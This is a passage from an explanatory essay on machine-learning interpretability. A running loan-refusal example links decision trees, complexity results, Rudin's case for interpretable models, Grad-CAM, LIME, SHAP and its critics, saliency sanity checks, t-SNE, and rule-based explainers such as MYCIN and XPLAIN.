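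Redundant conditions are common in practice. Izza and colleagues found them in 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees from algorithms designed to make trees as small as possible. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, one path had five conditions but needed only two. In some trees trained on larger datasets, redundant features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

A program can remove redundant conditions quickly. It drops each condition in turn and restores it only if a path to a different decision has become possible. In the example, it can drop "no missed payments" because the only path to approval still requires an income of at least 20 thousand.

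Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition, because a person can still follow a path with redundant conditions, and the path still accurately records the tests the tree applied. A lender could avoid mistaking this record for a list of reasons by removing the redundant conditions before printing the letter.

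### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

The procedure finds an explanation that cannot be shortened by deleting conditions, but a different set of conditions might be shorter. Finding the shortest explanation is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation such questions require.

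The models considered all have yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The linear models add up weights and apply a cut-off, as the lender does. The *decision diagrams* generalize decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. The neural networks have one or more layers between input and output.

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
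| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can some set of at most *k* inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

When a problem can be solved in *polynomial time*, the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For the other classes in the table, computer scientists know of no method that runs in polynomial time in the worst case, and most believe none exists. Most also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P is a class of counting problems.

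Questions about neural networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about linear models or decision diagrams, which supports the usual belief that neural networks are less interpretable. But neither linear models nor decision diagrams are easier for every question, because their structures help with different questions.

In a linear model, each input changes the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs. A program can therefore rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision. It can flip the strongest ones to reverse the decision with the fewest changes, or find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision by holding the strongest ones fixed. Ranking doesn't help count the input combinations that lead to a decision, because many different combinations of weights can add up to more than the cut-off.

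Counting cases is easy in a decision tree because each case follows exactly one path, so a program can count the cases on each path and add the counts. Finding the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee a decision is hard because those values must rule out every path to the opposite decision. An input that rules out one path may not rule out another, so the program may have to try a great many combinations.

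An applicant who wants the shortest reason might therefore prefer a linear model, while an inspector might prefer a tree to find out what share of possible applicants with missed payments would get a loan. But the difference between the models is smaller than it looks in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently approximate this share for a linear model, and can efficiently calculate it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in a scoring system. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for neural networks.

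These results describe how much work a computer must do in the worst case, not how much a person must do. By this measure, a linear model with 10,000 inputs is highly interpretable, although nobody could follow its calculation. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim that theirs is the right one.

### Rudin's case for using interpretable models

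Rudin argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, organizations should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A second model that explains a black box by imitating it must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect imitation could replace the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%.

Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of these wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). With the loan formula's three inputs, only 3% would. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three-rule list above ignores the charge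 too, but anyone reading it can see that and allow for it.

The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This doesn't show that a neural network would have been no better than the list, because COMPAS, as Rudin points out, isn't a machine learning model. Experts designed it using surveys, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

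In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect this. When data is limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand, though this isn't guaranteed and someone still has to find the model.

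Rudin accepts that an accurate interpretable model can be hard to find. The search for a small, accurate model is computationally hard, and it needs people who know the subject well enough to judge what counts as interpretable. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to sell a model that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

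### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns, such as loan forms and medical records. Recent studies of such data give mixed results, partly because they compare different models.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict which of them had ever had a heart attack. It tests ten models, including logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees (large collections of trees that correct each other's errors), a neural network and two *tabular foundation models* (large networks already trained to make predictions from tables). For each model, it measures the chance that someone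 who has had a heart attack gets a higher score than someone who hasn't.

The best foundation model scored 0.8440, the explainable boosting machine 0.8430 and logistic regression 0.8405. These models did not use two features that could be consequences of a heart attack diagnosis, such as having had a chest scan. The choice of features affected the scores far more than the choice of model, since including these two raised every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score about 88,000 people, compared with 19 minutes for the best foundation model.

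The additive model was also useful for examining fairness. At a single cut-off, it detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Deleting the terms that involved sex left a gap of about four percentage points, because other features partly stood in for sex. Editing those terms and adjusting the starting score for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. The readable model made the source of the gap easier to see, but it wasn't necessary for fixing it, since giving men and women different cut-offs worked just as well and also worked for boosted trees.

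The loss in performance can be much larger for simpler models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression was within 0.04 of a leading boosted-tree program on three datasets but more than 0.4 behind on three others. On one of those three, logistic regression scored 0.358, a single decision tree scored 0.932, and the boosted-tree program scored 0.974. A bank that tried only logistic regression on data like this might wrongly conclude that interpretable models don't work.

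The best opaque models have also improved. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, so an interpretable model that matches boosted trees may still be less accurate than the best opaque model. Two points would mean 2,000 more correct decisions for a lender with 100,000 applications. The heart attack study found no comparable lead, so the advantage varies between tasks.

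Researchers have tried to make foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that bases each prediction on past cases and shows how much weight each case received. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a similar model without visible weights. But the network still determines which cases are similar by converting each one into a list of 512 numbers, so a loan applicant could see which earlier borrowers counted against her without knowing why the model rated them as similar to her.

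Other comparisons mostly find that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. It also cites research on public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Billa and colleagues, who ran their sixteen methods on 216 datasets, found no interpretable method that was consistently best at classifying cases. They also found that models designed to stay small took much longer to train, which supports Rudin's point about the resources such models require.

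A short formula would make little sense for images, since nobody can interpret a weight on a single pixel. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can see which comparisons affected the result, though they can't do the comparisons by hand.

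The evidence supports Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model will match the best black box on any particular task. This makes her weaker proposal the more practical one. A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by testing an additive model, a tree and a rule list alongside its network on its own data. If the network is two points better, the bank still has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a calculation its customers can't check. Lipton warns against giving up accuracy merely to satisfy an institution's distrust of new methods, and in medicine the lost accuracy might harm patients.

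### Whether rules show how but not why

Doran and colleagues object that rules show how a system decides but not why. In their view, an interpretable model lets people explain a decision but doesn't supply the explanation. The loan formula is a good test of this objection, because whether the objection is fair depends on what the applicant means by "why".

If the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved a neighbour with the same income and debts, she can find the complete answer in the formula. The neighbour had no missed payments and scored 0.5. The applicant has to do the subtraction herself, so Doran and colleagues are right that the model doesn't produce the explanation, but it seems wrong to say that the formula shows only how the lender decided. If she can do the arithmetic, the formula also meets one of Besold and Uckelman's conditions for an explanation, because it helps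 her act in a more informed way.

The objection is stronger if she asks why a missed payment takes 0.8 points off her score. The lender could answer that this weight best fit the data on its past borrowers, but she would need those records to check. The calculation also doesn't explain why people who miss payments are more likely to default, or why it is fair to count last winter's payments against her.

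Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. In the hospital records, those patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone who could read the model would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but would need to know about the treatment to understand why. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have denied asthma patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

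## Comprehensible systems, which add words, pictures or scores to the output

The third lender, which sends "debt ratio, missed payments" with its refusal, uses a large neural network. Some method has to pick those words out of everything the network computes. Several methods can do this, and they don't always pick the same words.

### Heatmaps

For image-recognition systems, the usual symbol is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that mattered to the output. Most heatmap methods use *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if one number in the calculation rose slightly.

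Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the best-known methods. It needs a picture, a class such as "tiger cat", and access to the inside of a convolutional network, which scans pictures for patterns. For each pattern, the network's last scanning layer produces a grid of activations that records where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM then computes

*α*<sub>k</sub> = average over the grid of ∂*y*/∂*A*<sub>k</sub>

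heatmap = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

Here *y* is the score for "tiger cat", *A*<sub>k</sub> is the grid for pattern *k*, and *α*<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the score depends on that pattern. Negative totals become zero because those squares probably belong to other classes. The result is coarse, only 14 × 14 squares in the networks used, and a program stretches it over the picture.

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" heatmap covers the cat and the "boxer" heatmap covers the dog. This shows the user where the evidence was, but Selvaraju and colleagues admit that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose this kind of cat. They therefore combined it with *guided backpropagation*, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative ones. The combined image highlighted the cat's stripes and pointed ears, but the user still has to know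 that tiger cats have stripes and guess that the stripes influenced the classification.

To test the heatmaps, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the hottest region and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of images, including those the network had misclassified, and plain gradients failed on 61.1%. This test measures how well the heatmap matches people's boxes, not how well it shows what the network used. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the water and fail the test.

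Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) call heatmaps superficial "hints" in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. They think a heatmap may help a researcher debug a network but won't help a lay person understand why it misclassified something.

### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works with any model because it only needs to run the model, not look inside it. It explains one output at a time:

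1. Divide the input into parts that people recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, using no more than a chosen number of parts.

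LIME gives the user a short list of words or patches, each with a positive or negative weight. In one test, a program sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME showed that the program relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" to classify one message. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A person still had to recognize that these words have nothing to do with religion.

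The parts used in an explanation have to suit the model. A list of image patches could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere. If the model's output is highly non-linear even near the original input, no linear model will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

The random copies are another weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant copies less weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and argues that users shouldn't overlook them.

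### Dividing the score between the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a group of people, called the *background data*.

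SHAP starts with the average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, noting how the expected output changes. Since the order can matter, each feature gets its average change over all possible orders:

*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output for someone who shares the applicant's values for those features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

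Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness proof. They consider methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they require three properties. The total must match the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee found a different weighting of the altered copies of the input that does.

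The number of sets doubles with every feature, from 16 for four features to over a billion for 30, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of the sets. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that these estimates can be unstable. In their credit-scoring example, a lender runs SHAP twice on the same decision with different random seeds and gets a different list of important features each time.

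### Captions and concept labels

A captioning network writes a sentence about a picture, having learned from captions that people wrote. The caption only has to describe the picture, so if a system labels a photograph "factory" and adds "a man at a workbench", the workbench may not have affected the label, and the user can only assume that it did. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the words of captions and found that its heat maps often highlighted the right region, even though the training data didn't match words to regions. This links a word to part of the picture, but not to the label. Unlike captions, written explanations are supposed to give the system's reasons.

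Concept labels name what a part of a network responds to. Network dissection, which Doran and colleagues cite, starts with pictures in which people have outlined and named objects, materials and colours. It finds the regions of these pictures where each unit is most active, and names the unit after the concept whose outlines best overlap those regions. It can only use the names people gave to the outlines, so the neuron that Cammarata traced to a V shape might have been called "cat" or "car" if nobody had outlined any V shapes. The user also has to check whether the unit affected the output in question.

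### One refusal and two reference applicants

The second lender's formula can be understood without SHAP, so it is useful for checking SHAP's answers. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, argues that guarantees for such methods tend to hold only in simple cases like this one. Success on the formula is therefore weak evidence that SHAP works on a large network, though a problem found even in this simple case is harder to dismiss.

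For a linear model whose features are independent of each other, Lundberg and Lee show that each feature's SHAP value is simply

weight × (applicant's value − average value)

The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments, and the formula gives her −1.1. Suppose the lender first compares her with its average applicant, who has an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 missed payments. It then compares her with a smaller group, whose averages are an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.3 and two missed payments.

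| | All applicants | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | −1.2 | 0 |
| Applicant's score | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Both columns use the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic is correct. But her missed payments are the main reason for the refusal in one explanation and absent from the other. If the lender sends only the names of the features with negative contributions, a letter based on the second comparison will mention only her debts.

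Miller found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and here the reference applicant determines the comparison. The first column explains why she was refused when the average applicant would have been approved. The second explains why she scored lower than people who would also have been refused, which is probably not what she asked. Molnar's April 2025 post on this dependence, in the newsletter *Mindful Modeler*, is subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA". Height hardly distinguishes a player from other professional basketball players, though it does distinguish him from everyone else.

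SHAP can also assign a contribution to a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Suppose people with the applicant's postcode earn 35 thousand on average, against 40 thousand for all applicants, and that postcode is unrelated to debts and missed payments. Revealing her postcode lowers her expected score by 0.25 if SHAP does so before revealing her income, and has no effect if it does so afterwards. Averaging the two gives the postcode a contribution of −0.125, even though its weight in the formula is zero, and income's contribution shrinks from −0.5 to −0.375.

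This result follows from Lundberg and Lee's full definition, but their simplified version, which treats features as independent, gives the postcode a value of zero. A regulator who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood could therefore get either answer from a tool called SHAP. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values introduces further complications, such as the need to reason about causes. In the loan case, someone would have to decide whether a postcode that affects the score only through income should count.

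### When the methods disagree

The choice of attribution method can matter as much as the choice of reference applicant. Two other common methods are the plain gradient, which for a linear formula is the weight, and the gradient multiplied by the applicant's own value.

| | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt ratio | −4 | −2 | −0.8 |
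| Missed payments | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

The gradient and gradient × input rank her debt ratio first, while SHAP ranks her missed payments first. Her income helps her under gradient × input and hurts her under SHAP. All three methods describe the formula correctly, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of an input. Gradient × input compares her with someone who has no income, no debts and no missed payments. SHAP compares her with the average applicant.

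LIME would add to the disagreement. A linear model fitted directly to the three numbers would return the formula's weights, as the gradient does. If the lender limited the linear model to two features, it would leave one out.

Anyone can find out why the columns differ when the model is a formula, but a bank using a network sees several rankings and has nothing simple to compare them with. It could also choose the ranking it likes best, which Martens and colleagues call cherry-picking. In their example, which uses counterfactuals, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, had been in her job longer and had asked for a smaller loan, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man.

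### Heatmaps that ignore the network

Nobody can check a heatmap by arithmetic, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new heatmap at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

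Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps barely changed, and the combined method that had brought out the cat's stripes also failed. Gradient × input gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but people could still make out the shape of the bird in the test picture, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves much of it visible, especially if its background is black and therefore zero.

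In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some heatmaps for these networks still highlighted the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognized it. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, also produced images similar to some of the heatmaps.

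*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these 2018 results by showing that the outcome depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test as well as plain gradients did, with heatmaps that picked out the right object and looked different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, there may be little else to highlight. The 2021 result therefore shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network, but it doesn't help someone tell whether the network produced a particular heatmap of a single bird.

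Several later papers use the checks as a test that an explanation method should pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomized weights. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its heatmaps became less similar to the originals as it randomized more layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity for its own type of network, and interprets this as suggesting that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

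A method that fails the checks on a given task is unsuitable for finding out what a network learned from that task. Passing shows only that the method's heatmaps depend on the network's weights in some way. A program that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would also pass, since new weights would give a new pattern.

### Shapley scores for features that do nothing

The critics of SHAP have an even simpler test case. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes-or-no features, which can be called A and B:

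| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. When A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is. The average of all four outputs is 0.75, and the average of the two rows where B is "yes" is 1.25. Revealing A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so A's average contribution is 0. Revealing B first raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing it second changes nothing, so SHAP gives B 0.25, which is all the credit, even though B has no effect on the output when A is "yes".

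Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example, in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities its students will do. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their background or subject. Yet for an honours student from a city who studies science, the SHAP scores are 0 for being an honours student, about 0.08 for living in a city and −0.5 for studying science.

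SHAP measures how expectations about the output change as feature values become known, and it can be defended on those terms. Someone who knew only that B was "yes" should expect a higher output than average. But few people who see a score of 0 beside a feature will read it that way. A person who wants a different output has to change A, but if she relied on the scores she would try changing B.

Defenders of SHAP could also object that the examples are artificial, since the critics chose the outputs 1.5 and −0.5 to make A's two contributions cancel. Létoffé and colleagues answer that the same thing can happen in models with continuous inputs and smooth-looking outputs. They also quote a defence of SHAP based on discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is true, but their examples don't show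 how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually use.

The critics keep Shapley's rule but trace the problem to using expected outputs as *v*(*S*). In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) instead set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output, and to 0 otherwise. Izza and colleagues use the same idea of a sufficient set to shorten paths through decision trees. With the new *v*(*S*), A gets 1 and B gets 0 in the two-feature case.

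The repair gives a less useful answer for the loan. No two of the applicant's three values guarantee the refusal, because changing the third could have led to approval. All three together do guarantee it, so each gets a one-third share and the postcode gets none. The lender no longer has to choose a reference applicant, but the applicant can't tell from three equal shares which problem was the largest.

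Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from SHAP and the new method on 11 datasets, giving both the same samples. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers with four measurements each, but 0.2 or less on several larger datasets and zero for pictures of handwritten digits. The two methods measure different things once there are many features, although users can't tell from low agreement which ranking to prefer.

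### Maps with misleading distances

Doran and colleagues also count t-SNE plots as comprehensible. Suppose a bank has 200 numbers about each of its borrowers. t-SNE turns the distances between borrowers into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges a dot for each borrower on a page so that each has roughly the same neighbours as before. The person making the plot chooses about how many neighbours each borrower has.

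A loan officer who sees an applicant's dot in a cluster of defaulters on a t-SNE plot can reasonably infer that the applicant resembles some of them. The distance between clusters is a much less reliable guide, because t-SNE mainly keeps close neighbours together and gives little weight to where everyone else is placed. Cluster size is also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts what counts as "near" to how crowded each borrower's surroundings are, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally large.

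The clumps may not be real, because t-SNE can make clumps out of random data when the number of neighbours is set low enough. Another run can also arrange the same borrowers differently. The officer can guard against this by asking for several plots with different settings and checking any apparent group against the original numbers.

### Why the level is a matter of degree

Doran and colleagues treat comprehensibility as a matter of degree because users must supply part of the explanation themselves, even when the system adds numbers to the words. A loan officer who has often seen people fall behind after losing a job may see −1.2 for missed payments and conclude that the applicant is about to lose her income. The applicant, who missed both payments while changing banks, may conclude that the lender is punishing her for a mix-up. Both explanations fit the numbers, but neither comes from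 the formula, which doesn't include jobs or banks.

Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a 1983 interview in which a BBC reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman argued that a proper answer would depend on what the reporter already knew. A list of attributions is the same for everyone, so people who know different things will fill in what it leaves unexplained in different ways.

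A lender can give the applicant more information. If it lists only "debt ratio, missed payments", she can't tell which mattered more. She can if it gives her the three attributions, and if it also describes the reference applicant, she knows whom it compared her with. If she also learns that the model is linear, she can divide the attribution for missed payments, −1.2, by the difference of 1.5 missed payments to get the weight, −0.8. Once she has done the same for her income and debts, she has the whole formula, and the system has become interpretable to her. If she did the same division for the third lender's network, the result might be wrong for the next applicant, or even for her after one more missed payment.

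## Explanatory systems, which produce their own explanation

The fourth lender sends the applicant a finished argument along with the refusal. Doran and colleagues want the machine rather than the user to supply this argument, but they don't specify how good it has to be. Besold and the philosopher Sara Uckelman took up that question the following year.

### Four conditions

Besold and Uckelman point out that "Why is that car red?" has several possible answers. For example, the car reflects light of certain wavelengths, somebody painted it red, and red is its owner's favourite colour. The wavelengths might satisfy a pupil in a physics lesson, but police officers who had been searching for a blue car with that number plate would want to hear about the paint. For AI systems, Besold and Uckelman set four conditions:

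- **Communicative effectiveness.** The user understands the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system more successfully afterwards.
- **Sufficient accuracy.** The explanation is accurate enough for this system, user and situation. A designer may give up some accuracy to make it clearer.
- **Sufficient truth.** The explanation is truthful enough, though it may simplify or leave things out.
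- **Epistemic satisfaction.** The user feels that her search for an explanation is over.

They consider each condition necessary and the four together sufficient. They don't make clear how accuracy differs from truth.

Communicative effectiveness is the easiest to test. Besold and Uckelman relate it to a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets this standard if its users perform better after seeing what it has learned than after studying only the training data. A lender could give some loan officers the system's explanations and others only the past cases, then compare how well the two groups judge new applications.

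The requirement that an explanation satisfy its recipient is stranger, because a suspicious applicant might never feel satisfied. No letter, however good, could then count as an explanation for her. Besold and Uckelman accept something close to this, since they hold that no single answer is guaranteed to explain a decision to everybody.

The conditions also allow an explanation to come either from the process that made the decision or from a second process that writes it afterwards. In the second case, the system needs a way to keep the explanation consistent with the decision, and the main approaches to building explanatory systems differ most on this point.

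### MYCIN and its rules

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realized that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

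Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how this worked:

1. MYCIN starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It finds the rules that could settle the matter and tries to establish their conditions, either by using further rules or by asking the doctor.
2. It records every goal in a *history tree*, with the rules it tried and the reason any of them failed.
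3. It translates rules into English automatically. All the rules combine about 60 basic elements, and each element has an English template.

In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types "WHY", the program moves up the tree. It prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and shows the rule it is trying to use. Another "WHY" reveals that the category will help identify the organism. "HOW" moves down the tree to the rules behind an established fact. If the doctor entered the fact, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

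An explanatory system's explanations come from the process that made the decision. MYCIN, for example, prints the rules it ran, so its explanations can't include a rule that played no part in the decision.

### Rules without reasons

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found them unhelpful. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, which exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it, and the program couldn't give it to a student.

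The order of MYCIN's questions also lacked an explanation. The program considered whether a patient had meningitis before whether the infection was bacterial because the rule's author listed the conditions in that order. It tried the rules in the order people entered them.

Clancey identified three kinds of missing knowledge: *strategy* (the plan for tackling the problem), *structure* (how diseases and symptoms are classified) and *support* (why a rule is correct). Adding support raises the question of where to stop. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied to learn that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. Clancey therefore wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the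 body, travels to a site and multiplies.

He later changed his mind about what a justification is. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he argued that it should record what was wrong with the previous version of a model, rather than prove that a rule is correct. He also regretted not treating explanation as a negotiation between the program and its user.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

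William Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large doses. The program's explanations paraphrased its code, so doctors could read about bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, but couldn't learn why the program lowered a dose. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

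His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded the reasons for its design. It started with two kinds of knowledge. The *domain model* contained facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The *domain principles* contained methods, for example lowering the dose if a patient has a condition that worsens a drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN matched the principle to the facts, added a potassium check to the program, and recorded which principle and facts had led to the check.

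When a doctor asked why the program wanted a potassium level, XPLAIN could look up this record. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can cause the same dangerous heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN's justification comes from the process that wrote the program making the decision, so it gives the real reason the check is there. If a fact in the domain model is wrong, the advice and the justification will both be wrong but consistent with each other. Swartout had rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program, covering three of the conditions that make patients sensitive to the drug.

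The method doesn't work for a neural network. A developer can record every change to the weights during training, but no principle of lending led to any particular change, so the record contains no reasons to report.

### The reasoning engine applied to the loan

Doran and colleagues' proposal leaves the network alone and adds a knowledge base and a reasoning engine. For the loan, the knowledge base could consist of two rules:

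two or more missed payments **and** a debt ratio above 0.4 → high risk

high risk → refuse

The lender's system would then produce its letter as follows:

1. The network refuses the application, and the system emits the symbols "missed payments: 2" and "debt ratio: 0.5".
2. The engine finds that both conditions of the risk rule hold, and concludes that the applicant is high-risk.
3. It applies the other rule and concludes that the lender should refuse her.
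4. Its conclusion matches the network's decision, so it prints the argument: she has missed two payments and spends more than 40% of her income on debts, which makes her high-risk, and the lender refuses high-risk applicants.

The engine produces this argument in a separate process, after the network has already decided. Suppose the network gives the same results as the second lender's formula. Someone with the same debts and missed payments as the applicant but an income of 60 thousand would score 0.4 and get the loan, although the two rules imply a refusal. Income therefore affected her result, but her letter doesn't mention it.

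The lender could use such disagreements to choose which cases to pass to a loan officer. Agreement is weaker evidence of how the network decided, since the engine would have printed the same argument about her debts even if the network had refused her because of her postcode. Clancey's objection also applies, because the knowledge base contains no reason for setting the limit at 0.4 rather than 0.5.

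### Systems that let the rules decide

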